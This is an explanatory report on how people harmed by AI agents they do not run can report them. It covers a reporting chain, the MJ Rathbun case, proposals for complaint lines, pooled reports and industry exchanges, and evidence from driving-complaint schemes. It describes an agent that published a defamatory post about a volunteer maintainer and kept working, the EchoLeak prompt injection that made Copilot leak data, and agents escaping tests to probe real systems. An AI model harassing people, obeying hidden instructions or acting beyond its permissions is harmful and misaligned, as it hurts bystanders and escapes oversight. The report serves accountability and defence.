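# How Bystanders Can Report Misbehaving AI Agents

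## What a bystander report is and the steps it must pass

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, online or through a machine, with little step-by-step human direction. Agents answer customers, book travel, write and submit software, drive taxis and deliver food. Much of this work affects people who never chose to deal with an agent, such as someone who receives a message, runs a website or crosses the road. A bystander is a person or organisation that witnesses or suffers from an agent's behaviour but neither runs nor uses the agent. A bystander report is a bystander's account of the harm, sent in the hope that someone will stop it or put it right.

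Such a report may have to pass between several parties. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and can change or stop it. The model vendor is the company whose hosted AI model the agent calls, and it logs those calls against an account. The platform is the website, network or service on which the agent acts. A robotaxi company may fill all three roles. When an agent runs on a home computer, the operator, vendor and platform may know nothing of one another.

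That separation divides the evidence among different parties. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's servers. The affected company has a record of the traffic but cannot use it to identify the account behind the agent. The model vendor has the account and the model calls but cannot see what the agent did with the answers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an agent's downstream effects may also be invisible to whoever deployed it. A bystander may therefore have the only evidence that anything went wrong.

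Users, employees and researchers also report problems with AI, and most existing channels suit them better than they suit bystanders. A user has an account, a transcript and the name of the product. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how people complained online in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's ChatGPT was validating conspiracy theories and encouraging users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The complaints worked without any formal system, but everyone knew whose product it was, and one company could reverse the change for all its users. An employee who discloses wrongdoing also knows who is responsible and may have internal documents to prove it, but the main risk is retaliation. Bystanders usually don't face retaliation from an employer, but they usually don't have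 documents either.

A bystander report is most similar to a researcher's flaw report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and an incident as a real event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Researchers often look for flaws on purpose and can try to reproduce them, while a bystander typically comes across an incident once, by accident. The reforms that Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes (a standard template, legal protection for good-faith testing, a centre to coordinate disclosure) mostly assume that the person reporting is a researcher. As for bystanders, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds only limited work on how to support voluntary reports, for example from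 people with little technical knowledge.

### The eight steps

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) trace an agent's action from the permission behind it to the point where an affected person can challenge it. They write that this path "breaks at its weakest missing connection". A bystander's report also follows a path that breaks this way.

1. The bystander notices harm. A traveller whose seat an agent has cancelled may find out only at the airport.
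2. The bystander recognises an agent. A worker whose entry in a shared database changes may see the change and have no idea that software made it.
3. The bystander finds a channel. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know what options existed. Only 3 of the 12 allowed anonymous reports.
4. The bystander submits evidence. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need the model, its version, the route by which people reached it and the location. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 experts, adds the agent's autonomy, delegation, memory and dealings with other agents. A bystander can usually offer a time, an account name and a copy of what appeared on the screen.
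5. The recipient triages the report, sorting it by credibility and urgency before anyone investigates.
6. Someone traces the agent to its operator, or at least to an account. (Technical means of doing this exist, mostly as proposals.)
7. Someone with power over the agent acts. An operator can reconfigure it or switch it off, a vendor can cut off the account, and a platform can remove what the agent posted.
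8. The reporter hears back, which may decide whether that person ever bothers to report again.

The share of harmful events that end in a remedy is the product of the pass rates at the first seven steps, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇. Here *p*₁ is the share of harmful events that a bystander notices, *p*₂ is the share of those in which the bystander recognises an agent, and so on up to *p*₇, the share of traced cases in which somebody acts. If every step let through 90% of what reached it, 48% of events would end in a remedy. At 80% per step, 21% would. If tracing succeeded one time in twenty and every other step worked perfectly, only 5% would, and no improvement to the reporting form would raise that figure. These numbers are invented, but they show why a well-designed channel can achieve almost nothing by itself.

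The formula is too strict about the sixth step. A report can sometimes skip that step, because a platform can suspend an account without learning who is behind it. However, the operator can still open another account.

Some evidence suggests that developers have given the later steps little public attention. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Forty clearly described the tools through which agents act, and 37 clearly described monitoring or activity traces. Only one clearly described a route for challenging an action, and it was about contestable AI in general rather than a running agent. One coder did most of the classification, the sample was not representative, and companies may have complaint procedures that they do not describe in public. The count therefore shows how little an outsider can learn about complaint routes from public documents,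 but not how many agents lack one.

### The MJ Rathbun incident

The best-documented example of a bystander trying to get through these steps comes from February 2026 and involves Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language, with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers maintain it on GitHub, a platform where programmers store code and propose changes, called "pull requests", to each other's projects.

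On 10 February, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request intended to make Matplotlib faster, according to NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected*. The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that connects an AI model to a person's computer and online services. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. Matplotlib required that a human understand any new code, and Shambaugh explained in a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had written up this task as practice for newcomers.

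The agent then searched the web for information about Shambaugh and, on 11 February, published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. It accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom", and mixed real details with invented ones. Shambaugh replied the next day with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), on his blog, The Shamblog. Mossdorf's *WTF*, a report for the German technology site heise, recounts that the agent posted an apology a day after its attack. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

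Shambaugh did not know who ran the agent. He asked for help analysing its public activity, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the account's history from GitHub. Shambaugh set out the data in a third post on The Shamblog. It showed the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared 8 hours in, and the agent carried on for another 51. In the same post, Shambaugh asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. He said they could write to him anonymously if they proved ownership by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts.

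The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, having left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh's fourth post reproduced the operator's account, which described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several vendors so that no one company saw everything the agent was doing, and supervised it only through messages of five to ten words. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and never explained why the agent was left running for six days afterward. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive.

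Shambaugh put 75% on the agent having written and published the attack without the operator's instruction, review or approval. He cited the 59 hours, the speed with which long posts followed one another, and the agent's personality file, a page of plain English that included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!" He was unsure whether the operator had written the file that way or the agent had edited it. He put 20% on the operator having directed or approved the attack, noting that the operator was unverifiable and could have sent instructions at any time during the 59 hours. He put the remaining 5% on a person pretending to be an agent, citing a Tsinghua University study which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

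These odds are only Shambaugh's estimate, and he was the target. The continuous activity is good evidence that software was running, but weaker evidence about who chose the victim. Willison (2026), in a link post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the behaviour plausible for an OpenClaw agent and added that it is trivial to prompt one into such things. Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario does not matter, since easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. It matters a good deal for reporting, though, because a message to a careless operator might end the harm, while the same message to an operator who ordered the attack would only confirm that it had reached its target.

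### Where the chain broke

The first two steps succeeded, largely by luck. The agent announced its attack in a comment on the closed pull request, where Shambaugh was bound to see it, and its website identified it as an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh had followed the spread of these agents and had time to write a rebuttal the same day. He called himself "an almost uniquely well-prepared target" in a reply to the operator, quoted in 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*. Even so, about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

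Shambaugh ran into trouble at the third step. Matplotlib's moderators could hide comments and reject code within their own project, but they had no control over the agent's blog, where the attack was posted. Matplotlib's *Community management guide* refers breaches of a platform's terms to that platform. The blog's address shows that GitHub hosted it, so GitHub could have removed both the post and the account. But Shambaugh asked GitHub's staff not to delete the account, because he wanted a public record to survive. Removal can protect a victim but also destroy evidence. His only way to reach the operator was a public appeal.

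Shambaugh could document what the agent had done in public, but the operator held the prompts and the history of the personality file. No organisation was responsible for triage, so journalists and internet forums did it, with mixed results. The news site Ars Technica published an article containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later retracted it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, filed the case as *Incident 1373*, but four of its six reports are Shambaugh's own posts, and the summary still lists the operator and the model as unidentified.

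Tracing failed outright. 12 Grams of Carbon was only partly right to argue that there was nobody to complain to because OpenClaw runs on the user's own hardware. The operator mentioned models from several providers, and any calls the agent made to them over the internet would have left records with a vendor. But each vendor would have seen only part of the agent's activity, and Shambaugh could not have known which ones to ask.

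The failure at the seventh step is the most instructive because better tracing would not have fixed it. By the operator's own account, the agent had passed on the negative reaction to its post. The operator, the one person who could switch the agent off, thus knew the substance of the complaint, but replied "you should act more professional" and left it running. Publicity seems to have made the difference, and most victims cannot count on it. When Shambaugh did hear back, he got an explanation he could not verify and an apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

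One case cannot show how often this happens. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment. Whether reports could help people less prepared than Shambaugh depends on questions his experience does not answer. These include whether a report should go first to the operator, the vendor, the platform or a public body, whether the recipient changes anything in response, and whether anyone can trace an agent whose operator wants to stay hidden. They also include which harms are never reported and who suffers them, how many reports are mistaken or malicious, and whether anyone is obliged to act on the rest.

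## Three views of where reports should go

Shambaugh posted his complaint publicly online because he could not find out who should receive it. Researchers and companies have proposed three main destinations for complaints like his. One proposal gives anything that might misbehave a visible identity, so that a stranger can complain to whoever controls it. Another sends reports to an independent body that pools them and looks for patterns. A third relies mainly on the organisations that run agents, since they hold the records that explain what went wrong. Only some of this work is about AI agents, and little of it was written with bystanders in mind, so some parts of each argument apply to bystanders' reports about agents better than others.

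### To the operator, through a visible identity

The legal scholar Strahilevitz (2006) made the fullest case for complaining to the operator in a paper on road traffic, *"How's My Driving?" for Everyone (and Everything?)*. He began with the placards on American trucks that ask other motorists to phone in compliments or complaints. A monitoring company takes the call and passes the details to the firm that runs the trucks. The firm usually investigates, counts the reports against each driver, and retrains or punishes drivers who keep getting them. Strahilevitz found insurers' studies of the placards promising, though he knew of none in a peer-reviewed journal, and he tried to explain why such a crude device might work.

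He blamed much bad driving on anonymity, since other motorists can see what a driver does but can't identify them. One study he cites found that people in convertibles drove more aggressively with the top up than with it down, even though people tend to put the top down in hot weather, which also makes them more irritable. Another found that areas outside metropolitan regions had 27% of the population but only 7% of road-rage incidents, though this is weaker evidence because country roads also have less traffic to provoke drivers. Anonymity also leaves victims of bad driving without a proportionate way to respond, and some retaliate by driving badly themselves.

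The people who see the most bad driving rarely tell anyone who could do something about it. In an experiment by Andrew McGarva and Michelle Steiner, participants drove their own cars with a researcher in the passenger seat. At a stop sign, an accomplice pulled up behind them and honked. Three-quarters of the participants said something negative out loud. Strahilevitz concluded that motorists already produce complaints without being paid, and that this information is wasted. Phoning a hotline takes time and brings the caller almost no benefit, since the two drivers will probably never meet again. In 1998, placards on 3,000 trucks belonging to the food distributor Sysco produced only 435 reports.

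Police do not make up for this, partly because they concentrate on offences that are easy to prove. In 2003, officers in Dane County, Wisconsin, wrote more than sixty speeding tickets for every tailgating ticket, although the state's data suggested tailgating contributed to slightly more crashes. The people affected may have a better idea of which behaviour does harm.

Strahilevitz took the theory behind his remedy from Robert Ellickson's study of cattle ranchers in rural California. When cattle strayed, the ranchers ignored trespass law and relied on norms of neighbourliness. This worked because the ranchers were "close-knit", meaning that they expected to deal with one another again and heard about anyone who behaved badly. Drivers on a city freeway are "loose-knit" because they rarely meet twice and don't hear how other drivers have behaved. A shared record of complaints could serve the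 same purpose as gossip, so that a driver who cuts off a stranger in the morning has a worse reputation with everybody by the evening.

He therefore proposed a compulsory scheme in which every motor vehicle in the United States would carry a placard with a unique number, front and rear. A motorist who saw bad driving would press a button on the dashboard and tell a national call centre the number, the points to deduct and the reason. Everyone could give a limited number of points each month, perhaps fifteen positive and fifteen negative. Vehicle owners would receive a bill for a civil fine if their negative points exceeded their positive ones, or a reward cheque if the balance was strongly positive. Insurers could use the data to set premiums. The call centre would know who had complained but would not tell the driver, which would protect callers from revenge and let staff spot people who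 abused the system. In a footnote, Strahilevitz added the closest thing in his scheme to a bystander report, a free phone number for pedestrians, cyclists and bus passengers.

Strahilevitz proposed small, frequent fines. If an offender pays a fine *F* with probability *p*, the expected penalty is *p* × *F*, so a 1% chance of a $1,000 fine and a 50% chance of a $20 fine both come to $10. Economists have often preferred the rare, heavy fine because catching more offenders costs money. He objected that the two policies produce very different amounts of information. With these invented odds, about 90% of drivers who committed ten offences would still have a clean record under the heavy fine, compared with about one in a thousand under the light one. Only the light fine would let an insurer tell safe drivers from dangerous ones. Small fines also reach people who could never pay the damages from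 a serious crash, and he doubted that anyone would sell insurance against such fines, so drivers would have to pay them personally.

Applied to AI agents, this is an argument for collecting many minor complaints instead of waiting for a lawsuit or a scandal. One unwanted message from an agent is hardly worth anyone's time, but fifty complaints about the same agent would give its operator, or the operator's insurer, useful information. The argument is weaker for agents than for drivers in two ways. First, Strahilevitz wanted such schemes only where people broadly agree on what good behaviour is, and expected noisy, unhelpful feedback elsewhere. Motorists agree about tailgating, but it is less clear that people agree about what an agent may do in public, given that some commenters took MJ Rathbun's side. (Strahilevitz did think that ratings could help new online communities develop norms, so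 the disagreement might shrink.) Second, the state records who owns each car, so a driver cannot shed a bad record. The operator of an AI agent is, for now, more like an online seller, who can open a new account after getting a poor reputation.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes an incident reporting system that starts from this problem. It has three parts: tools for collecting information and filing reports, ways to pick out the informative reports from many spurious ones, and methods for analysing and answering reports at scale. Its most unusual feature is that agents would file reports too. For example, an agent that receives malicious instructions from another agent could report them. Such reports would be especially valuable for agents that run on someone's own computer, because there is no company in between to monitor them.

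The proposal leaves open which organisation should respond when an agent runs locally, and it does not say that reports should go to the operator. Its main contribution to a complaint line is a way to identify agents. A report could include an agent identifier, a digital label that can link an agent to its operator, if the agent has one. People and companies might then prefer to deal with agents that carry identifiers, just as customers are more willing to ride with a stranger when a ride-hailing company has checked the driver's identity. Strahilevitz would have required everyone to display a number, while this approach depends on most operators choosing to use identifiers because they benefit from them. That could work well for an agent that wants to book a hotel room, since the hotel can turn it away, but a person targeted by an agent's blog post has no transaction to refuse.

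Strahilevitz's compulsory scheme also departs from simply telling the operator. Complaints made through the voluntary placards go to the firm that runs the trucks, but his national call centre would keep the record itself and bill the owner. He evidently did not expect every owner to act on complaints without a financial reason.

### To an independent body that pools reports

Dai and colleagues propose pooling reports about a system, because one person's bad experience does not necessarily mean that the system has a problem, while many similar experiences may. In their proposal, called aggregated individual reporting, people affected by a particular system report their experiences of it, an administrator analyses the reports together as they arrive, and certain results trigger action. Public incident databases, by contrast, mostly collect news stories about many different systems and count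 them.

They argue that the public finds failures nobody thought to test for. Their main example is the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which flattered users. OpenAI had not recognised the problem before release, and it is hard to see how any test could have covered everything people do with the product. Some users noticed that answers in their own field had got worse, and others made up absurd or dangerous prompts to see how far the flattery went. Likes and reposts on Twitter (now X) then gave a rough count of how many people agreed.

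That count worked because the failure affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming examples that suited social media. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises that they linked to ChatGPT, some of which had been going on for weeks. National magazines covered the stories, but when Dai and colleagues wrote in June 2025, OpenAI had announced no comparable remedy. They acknowledge the obvious explanation that no simple rollback could fix this problem. They also suspect that long personal stories, posted one by one, looked less like evidence of a fault in the system than a feed full of identical complaints. Two cases are too few to confirm that, but the general worry seems right that even a serious failure is unlikely to go viral if it harms a small group in a dull way.

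Two American reporting systems illustrate the case for pooling reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply to the customer, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or law that had come from studying the complaints as a whole. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System look for side effects that turn up more often than expected, so a single report matters mainly as part of a count. After COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of pooled reports helped to show that the extra risk fell on younger men, which no patient could have known from their own case.

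Vaccine reports include the brand and batch, but reports about agents usually lack such identifying details. Pooling requires every report to be about an identifiable system, and most of Dai and colleagues' examples involve people who know which one they are dealing with, such as ChatGPT users or loan applicants. One sample report does come from a non-user, whose partner has been hearing from a chatbot that they are a "chosen one", but this person knows what the partner has been using. A stranger who receives an abusive message from an agent may not know which system sent it.

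Even so, a pool of reports requires less information than a complaint line. Shambaugh had to find MJ Rathbun's operator in order to complain to them, but he could have contributed to a pool of reports about OpenClaw knowing only that the agent ran on OpenClaw, which its website stated. A hundred such reports could show that the software's default settings were causing trouble even if nobody traced a single operator, though they could not make any particular operator stop.

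Dai and colleagues also make a democratic argument for giving the public a way to object. Most efforts to involve the public in AI collect people's views on what rules a system should follow before its release. Dai and colleagues compare this to an election after which citizens have no further say, and argue that people must be able to withdraw their consent. This argument seems to apply more strongly to bystanders than to users, because a dissatisfied user can switch to another product, while someone contacted by other people's agents doesn't have that option.

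They leave open the harder question of who should run the pool. A developer knows when it changed its system and can reverse the change, but it can also define the scope narrowly or ignore the results. An outside group lacks that information and control, so it must rely on publicity or the courts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible and that people who did not speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result. But statistics from FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped bring about legislation. Funding is also difficult for outside groups. UberCheats, a browser extension once praised as an independent audit tool, no longer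 exists.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that reports should go to an independent body. Its report *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* calls for a government agency, professional association or similar outside body to receive three kinds of reports. The law would require organisations to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could report others voluntarily under clear guidelines. The public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own easily accessible channel, which CSET calls citizen reporting. A common classification would make the reports comparable across industries, and an investigative board, like those for transport accidents, would look for the root causes of the most serious cases.

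CSET recommends combining voluntary, mandatory and citizen reporting because each has gaps. In healthcare, relying on voluntary reports left some incidents unreported and produced data that analysts could not compare. Mandatory reports are more consistent, but they come only from the organisations the law covers and describe only the incidents it lists. Citizen reports can cover what is left, including harms that the responsible organisation has not noticed or does not want to disclose. But the people who file them have the least access to technical evidence, which is presumably why CSET wants a board that can investigate. The citizen channel matters most to bystanders, but CSET found only two organisations actively collecting citizen reports about AI.

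### To the organisations that hold the records

A bystander can often say what an agent did but almost never why. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that nobody can reliably prevent a repeat without knowing the cause, and that public information usually doesn't include it. They group causes into three kinds. Some are in the system, such as its training or the developer's standing instructions. Others are in the circumstances, such as an ambiguous task, a faulty tool or a web page containing hostile text. The rest are errors in how the agent used its information, such as overlooking a warning or choosing a bad plan. The same harmful action could come from any of these, and each would need a different fix.

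Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. Security researchers found that an attacker could make Copilot reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the recipient doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The public notices describe the attack but do not show whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and followed them anyway. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Microsoft fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked one way of exploiting it.

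The ChatGPT update supports their argument as much as it supports pooling. Thousands of users could see that the new version flattered them, but not the training changes that had caused it. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which concluded that several changes may have combined to produce the flattery, although each had looked beneficial on its own. More complaints would have made the company more certain that something was wrong, but would not have helped anyone find the cause.

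Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep full records: the instructions an agent received, the outside material it read, its written reasoning, the actions it took and the responses from its tools, all with times and version numbers. Incident reports would contain a redacted version, and investigators could ask for the rest. Written reasoning needs careful reading, since it does not always match how a model reached its answer. Companies may not keep these records for long. In 2025 Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers the option of having nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that a company extends when an investigation needs it. Somebody has to notice the incident before that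 period ends, and if the company's monitoring has missed it, that may have to be a bystander.

Ezell and colleagues compare incident databases run by civil society, by developers and by governments. Civil society groups accept reports about any company but lack the technical details. Developers have those details but little incentive to share their findings, and nobody outside can check their analysis. Governments can require companies to disclose the details and can compile them across the industry, so Ezell and colleagues favour legal duties over voluntary disclosure. They also warn that regulators may lack the expertise to interpret what they receive.

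A group of technology companies, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has since proposed a voluntary version. The alliance formed around the chip maker Nvidia in July 2026. Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not part of it at launch. On 4 August the alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system in which companies would learn from one another's security incidents without assigning blame. It would be governed independently so that no single vendor controls the findings. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the first version.

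According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the draft came after AI agents had escaped from controlled security tests and entered other organisations' real systems. Members would have to report three kinds of event:

- an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- it breaches confidential information;
- it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

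Members would also have to report certain near misses. An operator would have to report an incident even if the agent mistook the real environment for a simulation. Members would preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, tool calls and permissions. They would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, also reports a 72-hour limit for notifying customers.

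This would reverse the usual direction of a report. The company whose agent broke in would have to tell the company it broke into, which might otherwise never find out or might take months to work out who was responsible. A bystander in that position would not need to trace the agent or fill in a complaint form.

Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's aviation safety reporting system, and compared an agent's harness to a flight recorder. The harness is the software that connects an AI model to its tools, so it can record everything that passes between them. The two are separate in aviation, where NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and other staff, and accident investigators read the flight recorders. Pilots who report to NASA can escape some penalties for unintentional violations, whereas SAFE has no formal safe harbour to legally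 protect companies that disclose something damaging. The alliance is counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback", but it is much easier for a company to agree with a draft than to admit to a break-in.

SAFE was open for public comment in August 2026. In September, *AI security has to be built in the open*, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, still had a section for such drafts, and it is unclear whether the exchange has since started taking reports. As Axios describes it, the draft would also have done little for Shambaugh. MJ Rathbun published an insulting blog post, which is not unauthorised access, a breach of confidential information or a probe of anyone's system. Its operator was an anonymous individual, not a member company. The agent ran on OpenClaw,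 on a machine the operator controlled, so the best record of what the agent did was held by the person with the most reason to withhold it.

### Where the views fit together and where they part

A single report could serve all three purposes. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, which introduces the FLARE-AI reporting system, notes that developers often keep several inboxes for different problems and that telling one developer doesn't inform the others. Whoever finds a flaw has to spread the news, which a bystander is even less able to do. A shared intake point could forward the complaint to the operator if anyone can identify one, add it to a pool, and ask the model vendor to keep the relevant logs. The consumer finance complaints show that the first two are compatible. The bureau sends each complaint to a bank, and academics have still found troubling patterns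 across the complaints.

The people who use reports want different things from them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses, including preventing repeats, finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. A victim who wants an agent switched off tonight needs a quick answer from someone who controls it. An insurer can wait a year for better figures, so a system built for one could easily disappoint the other.

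The three views conflict over secrecy. SAFE promises confidentiality so that companies will admit their failures. Outside groups that pool reports often have no power except publicity, and Strahilevitz wanted insurers to see every driver's score. Ezell and colleagues suggest a compromise in which investigators see the sensitive records and the public gets partial releases or regular summaries. That would inform the public about trends, but it might not satisfy someone who wants to know who ran the agent that harmed them.

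Most of the other disagreements depend on facts. A complaint line to the operator is worth building only if strangers can reach operators and operators change something in response. If most operators would leave a misbehaving agent running, as MJ Rathbun's did, reports need to go to someone with power over them, but if most would act, a direct message may be the fastest remedy. The value of pooling reports depends on whether enough people report, whether they resemble the people harmed, and whether an administrator can separate real patterns from mistaken or malicious reports. Relying on operators' records makes most sense if bystanders seldom notice or report anything, and least if companies reveal only what the law requires. Trucking has the longest record on whether complaints to an operator change behaviour, because fleets have carried placards since the 1980s.

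## Whether complaint programmes changed how drivers and doctors behave

Most of the evidence that truck placards work comes from insurance companies. Strahilevitz collected results from five of them, and all five reported fewer crashes or lower costs after fleets put up placards.

| Insurer | Sample | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Hanover | 11 fleets, 445 trucks | Crash rate down 22% and crash costs down 52% after one year |
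| Great West | 78 trucking companies | Accident frequency down 53% and loss ratio improved by 51% over two years |
| John Deere | 63 companies | Accidents down 33% and loss ratio down 45% |
| Fireman's Fund | Not given | Accidents down 20% |
| Reliance | Not given | Crash costs down 35% in the first year |

A loss ratio is the cost of accident claims divided by the premiums an insurer earns. Strahilevitz also cites insurance studies in which electronic "black boxes" reduced accidents by only 20%. It would be surprising if a phone number on the back of a truck did better than a device that records the driving.

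The placards may not have caused all of these improvements. The Great West and John Deere figures came to Strahilevitz from Driver's Alert, a company that sells placard monitoring, and the Fireman's Fund and Reliance figures came from newspapers. An insurer or placard company that found no effect would have had little reason to publicise it, and Strahilevitz worried that someone might have suppressed such studies.

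He also raised the problem of regression to the mean. Suppose many fleets average ten crashes a year, but some have fifteen one year through bad luck. If those fleets then buy placards, they will probably have about ten crashes the following year even if the placards have no effect. This would look like a 33% reduction, the same as John Deere's. A fleet that has just had a bad year may also retrain its drivers or replace old trucks, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the placards.

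Another weakness of loss ratios is that they fall when premiums rise, so an insurer that charges a fleet more after a bad year can report a better ratio even if the fleet has the same number of crashes. The Hanover study was also fairly small. If its 445 trucks had 90 crashes in one year and 70 in the next (invented numbers that match its 22% drop), chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

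Strahilevitz was somewhat reassured that every available study pointed the same way, but they would also do so if the disappointing studies had disappeared. He pointed out that some insurers gave discounts to fleets with placards, which is better evidence because discounts cost insurers money. However, a discount can pay for itself even if the placards do nothing, as long as careful companies are more likely to sign up.

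Many fleet safety managers, however, did not rate placards highly in a survey of 28 safety measures. Strahilevitz thought the survey was flawed because it listed placards separately from "continuous tracking" of crashes, incidents and violations. Managers ranked that tracking third, and he thought it must partly rely on placard calls. He also noted that most of the managers were former truck drivers, who tend to resent feedback from motorists. Both points are reasonable, but these managers had more direct experience of fleet safety than anyone else in the debate. The insurers' figures justify a proper experiment, as Strahilevitz said, but they can't show whether placards reduce crashes or by how much.

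### Two ways a placard could work

Strahilevitz suggests two ways the placards might prevent crashes. The first is deterrence, because a driver who knows that any motorist can phone the boss may drive more carefully, even if nobody ever calls. The second is identification, because the company can use complaints to identify dangerous drivers and retrain or dismiss them.

Identifying risky drivers could have a large effect because a few drivers cause much of the trouble. Typically, 10–20% of a fleet's drivers receive complaints often, while about 80% rarely do. At most of the trucking firms in the industry's data, the worst 10–20% of drivers caused most of the collisions. If the worst 15% caused 60% of a fleet's crashes and retraining halved the number of crashes they caused, total crashes would fall by 30%, within the range the insurers reported. (The 60% and the halving are only for illustration.)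 Most calls also seem to be about dangerous driving. Unsafe lane changes made up 23% of calls to Driver's Alert, speeding 21%, weaving 15% and tailgating 11%. Another 8% were compliments.

But the worst drivers in one year include some who were just unlucky, and the drivers with the most complaints aren't necessarily the ones with the most crashes. Identifying the worst drivers also requires enough calls to tell drivers apart. Sysco received only about one call a year for every seven trucks, so most drivers would have had no complaints after a year however they drove. If placards produced a large drop in crashes within the first year, deterrence probably caused much of it.

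CRRC Georgia's *Safer Transit Options for Passengers* (2024) describes an experiment in the country of Georgia that tested deterrence without complaints. Observers rode on more than 300 minibus trips in 2016. On the first set of trips, they secretly recorded smoking, phone calls, illegal overtaking and other bad habits. On the second set, they told drivers on similar routes that they were watching, that someone would return unannounced in the coming weeks, and that the safest drivers would win a petrol voucher. These drivers had on average 8.3 fewer incidents per trip than comparable drivers who did not know about the observers.

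About two weeks later, observers rode with the same drivers again without telling them. Incidents rose by about 4 per trip, so roughly half of the improvement remained. This later result is more relevant to placards, because a driver with a placard knows that somebody might be watching but not who or when. The voucher may also have contributed, and two weeks is a short time. Drivers who were not warned drove no better than before, apart from a small change in speed that the researchers attributed to chance, so word of the monitoring apparently did not spread.

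Colleagues may also deter some unsafe driving. *The effect of incentive structures on driver behaviour and urban road safety* (Adego, Demeke and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study of 50 minibus drivers in Addis Ababa. One group joined a Telegram chat where the researchers posted everyone's weekly count of speeding and sharp braking. These drivers had one or two fewer safety alerts per week than drivers whose scores stayed private. Another group could earn a weekly bonus of 1,000 birr (about $7.50), minus 100 birr for each alert, but the results for that group were inconclusive.

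This resembles the shared reputation Strahilevitz wanted for motorists, except that the information came from GPS devices instead of other people on the road. The sample was tiny, and it became smaller because the researchers let some drivers choose their group. The median driver had only one alert a week at the start, so a few drivers with many alerts may account for most of the change. Adego and colleagues call their results preliminary and want a larger trial.

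### The Kenyan minibus trials

Researchers in Kenya have run the largest experiments on whether complaints from the public can make driving safer. Private minibuses called matatus carry much of the country's traffic. Their drivers earn more by picking up more passengers and usually don't pay for repairs, so they have good reason to hurry. In *Heckle and Chide*, Habyarimana and Jack (2009) tested stickers inside the minibuses that urged passengers to confront reckless drivers.

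They thought passengers stayed silent partly because each hoped someone else would speak. In their model of two passengers, one who speaks up suffers a harm *c*, which might be embarrassment or abuse from the driver. If one speaks, the driver slows down a little and both passengers receive a benefit δ. If both speak, the driver slows down more and both passengers receive a larger benefit Δ, which exceeds *c*.

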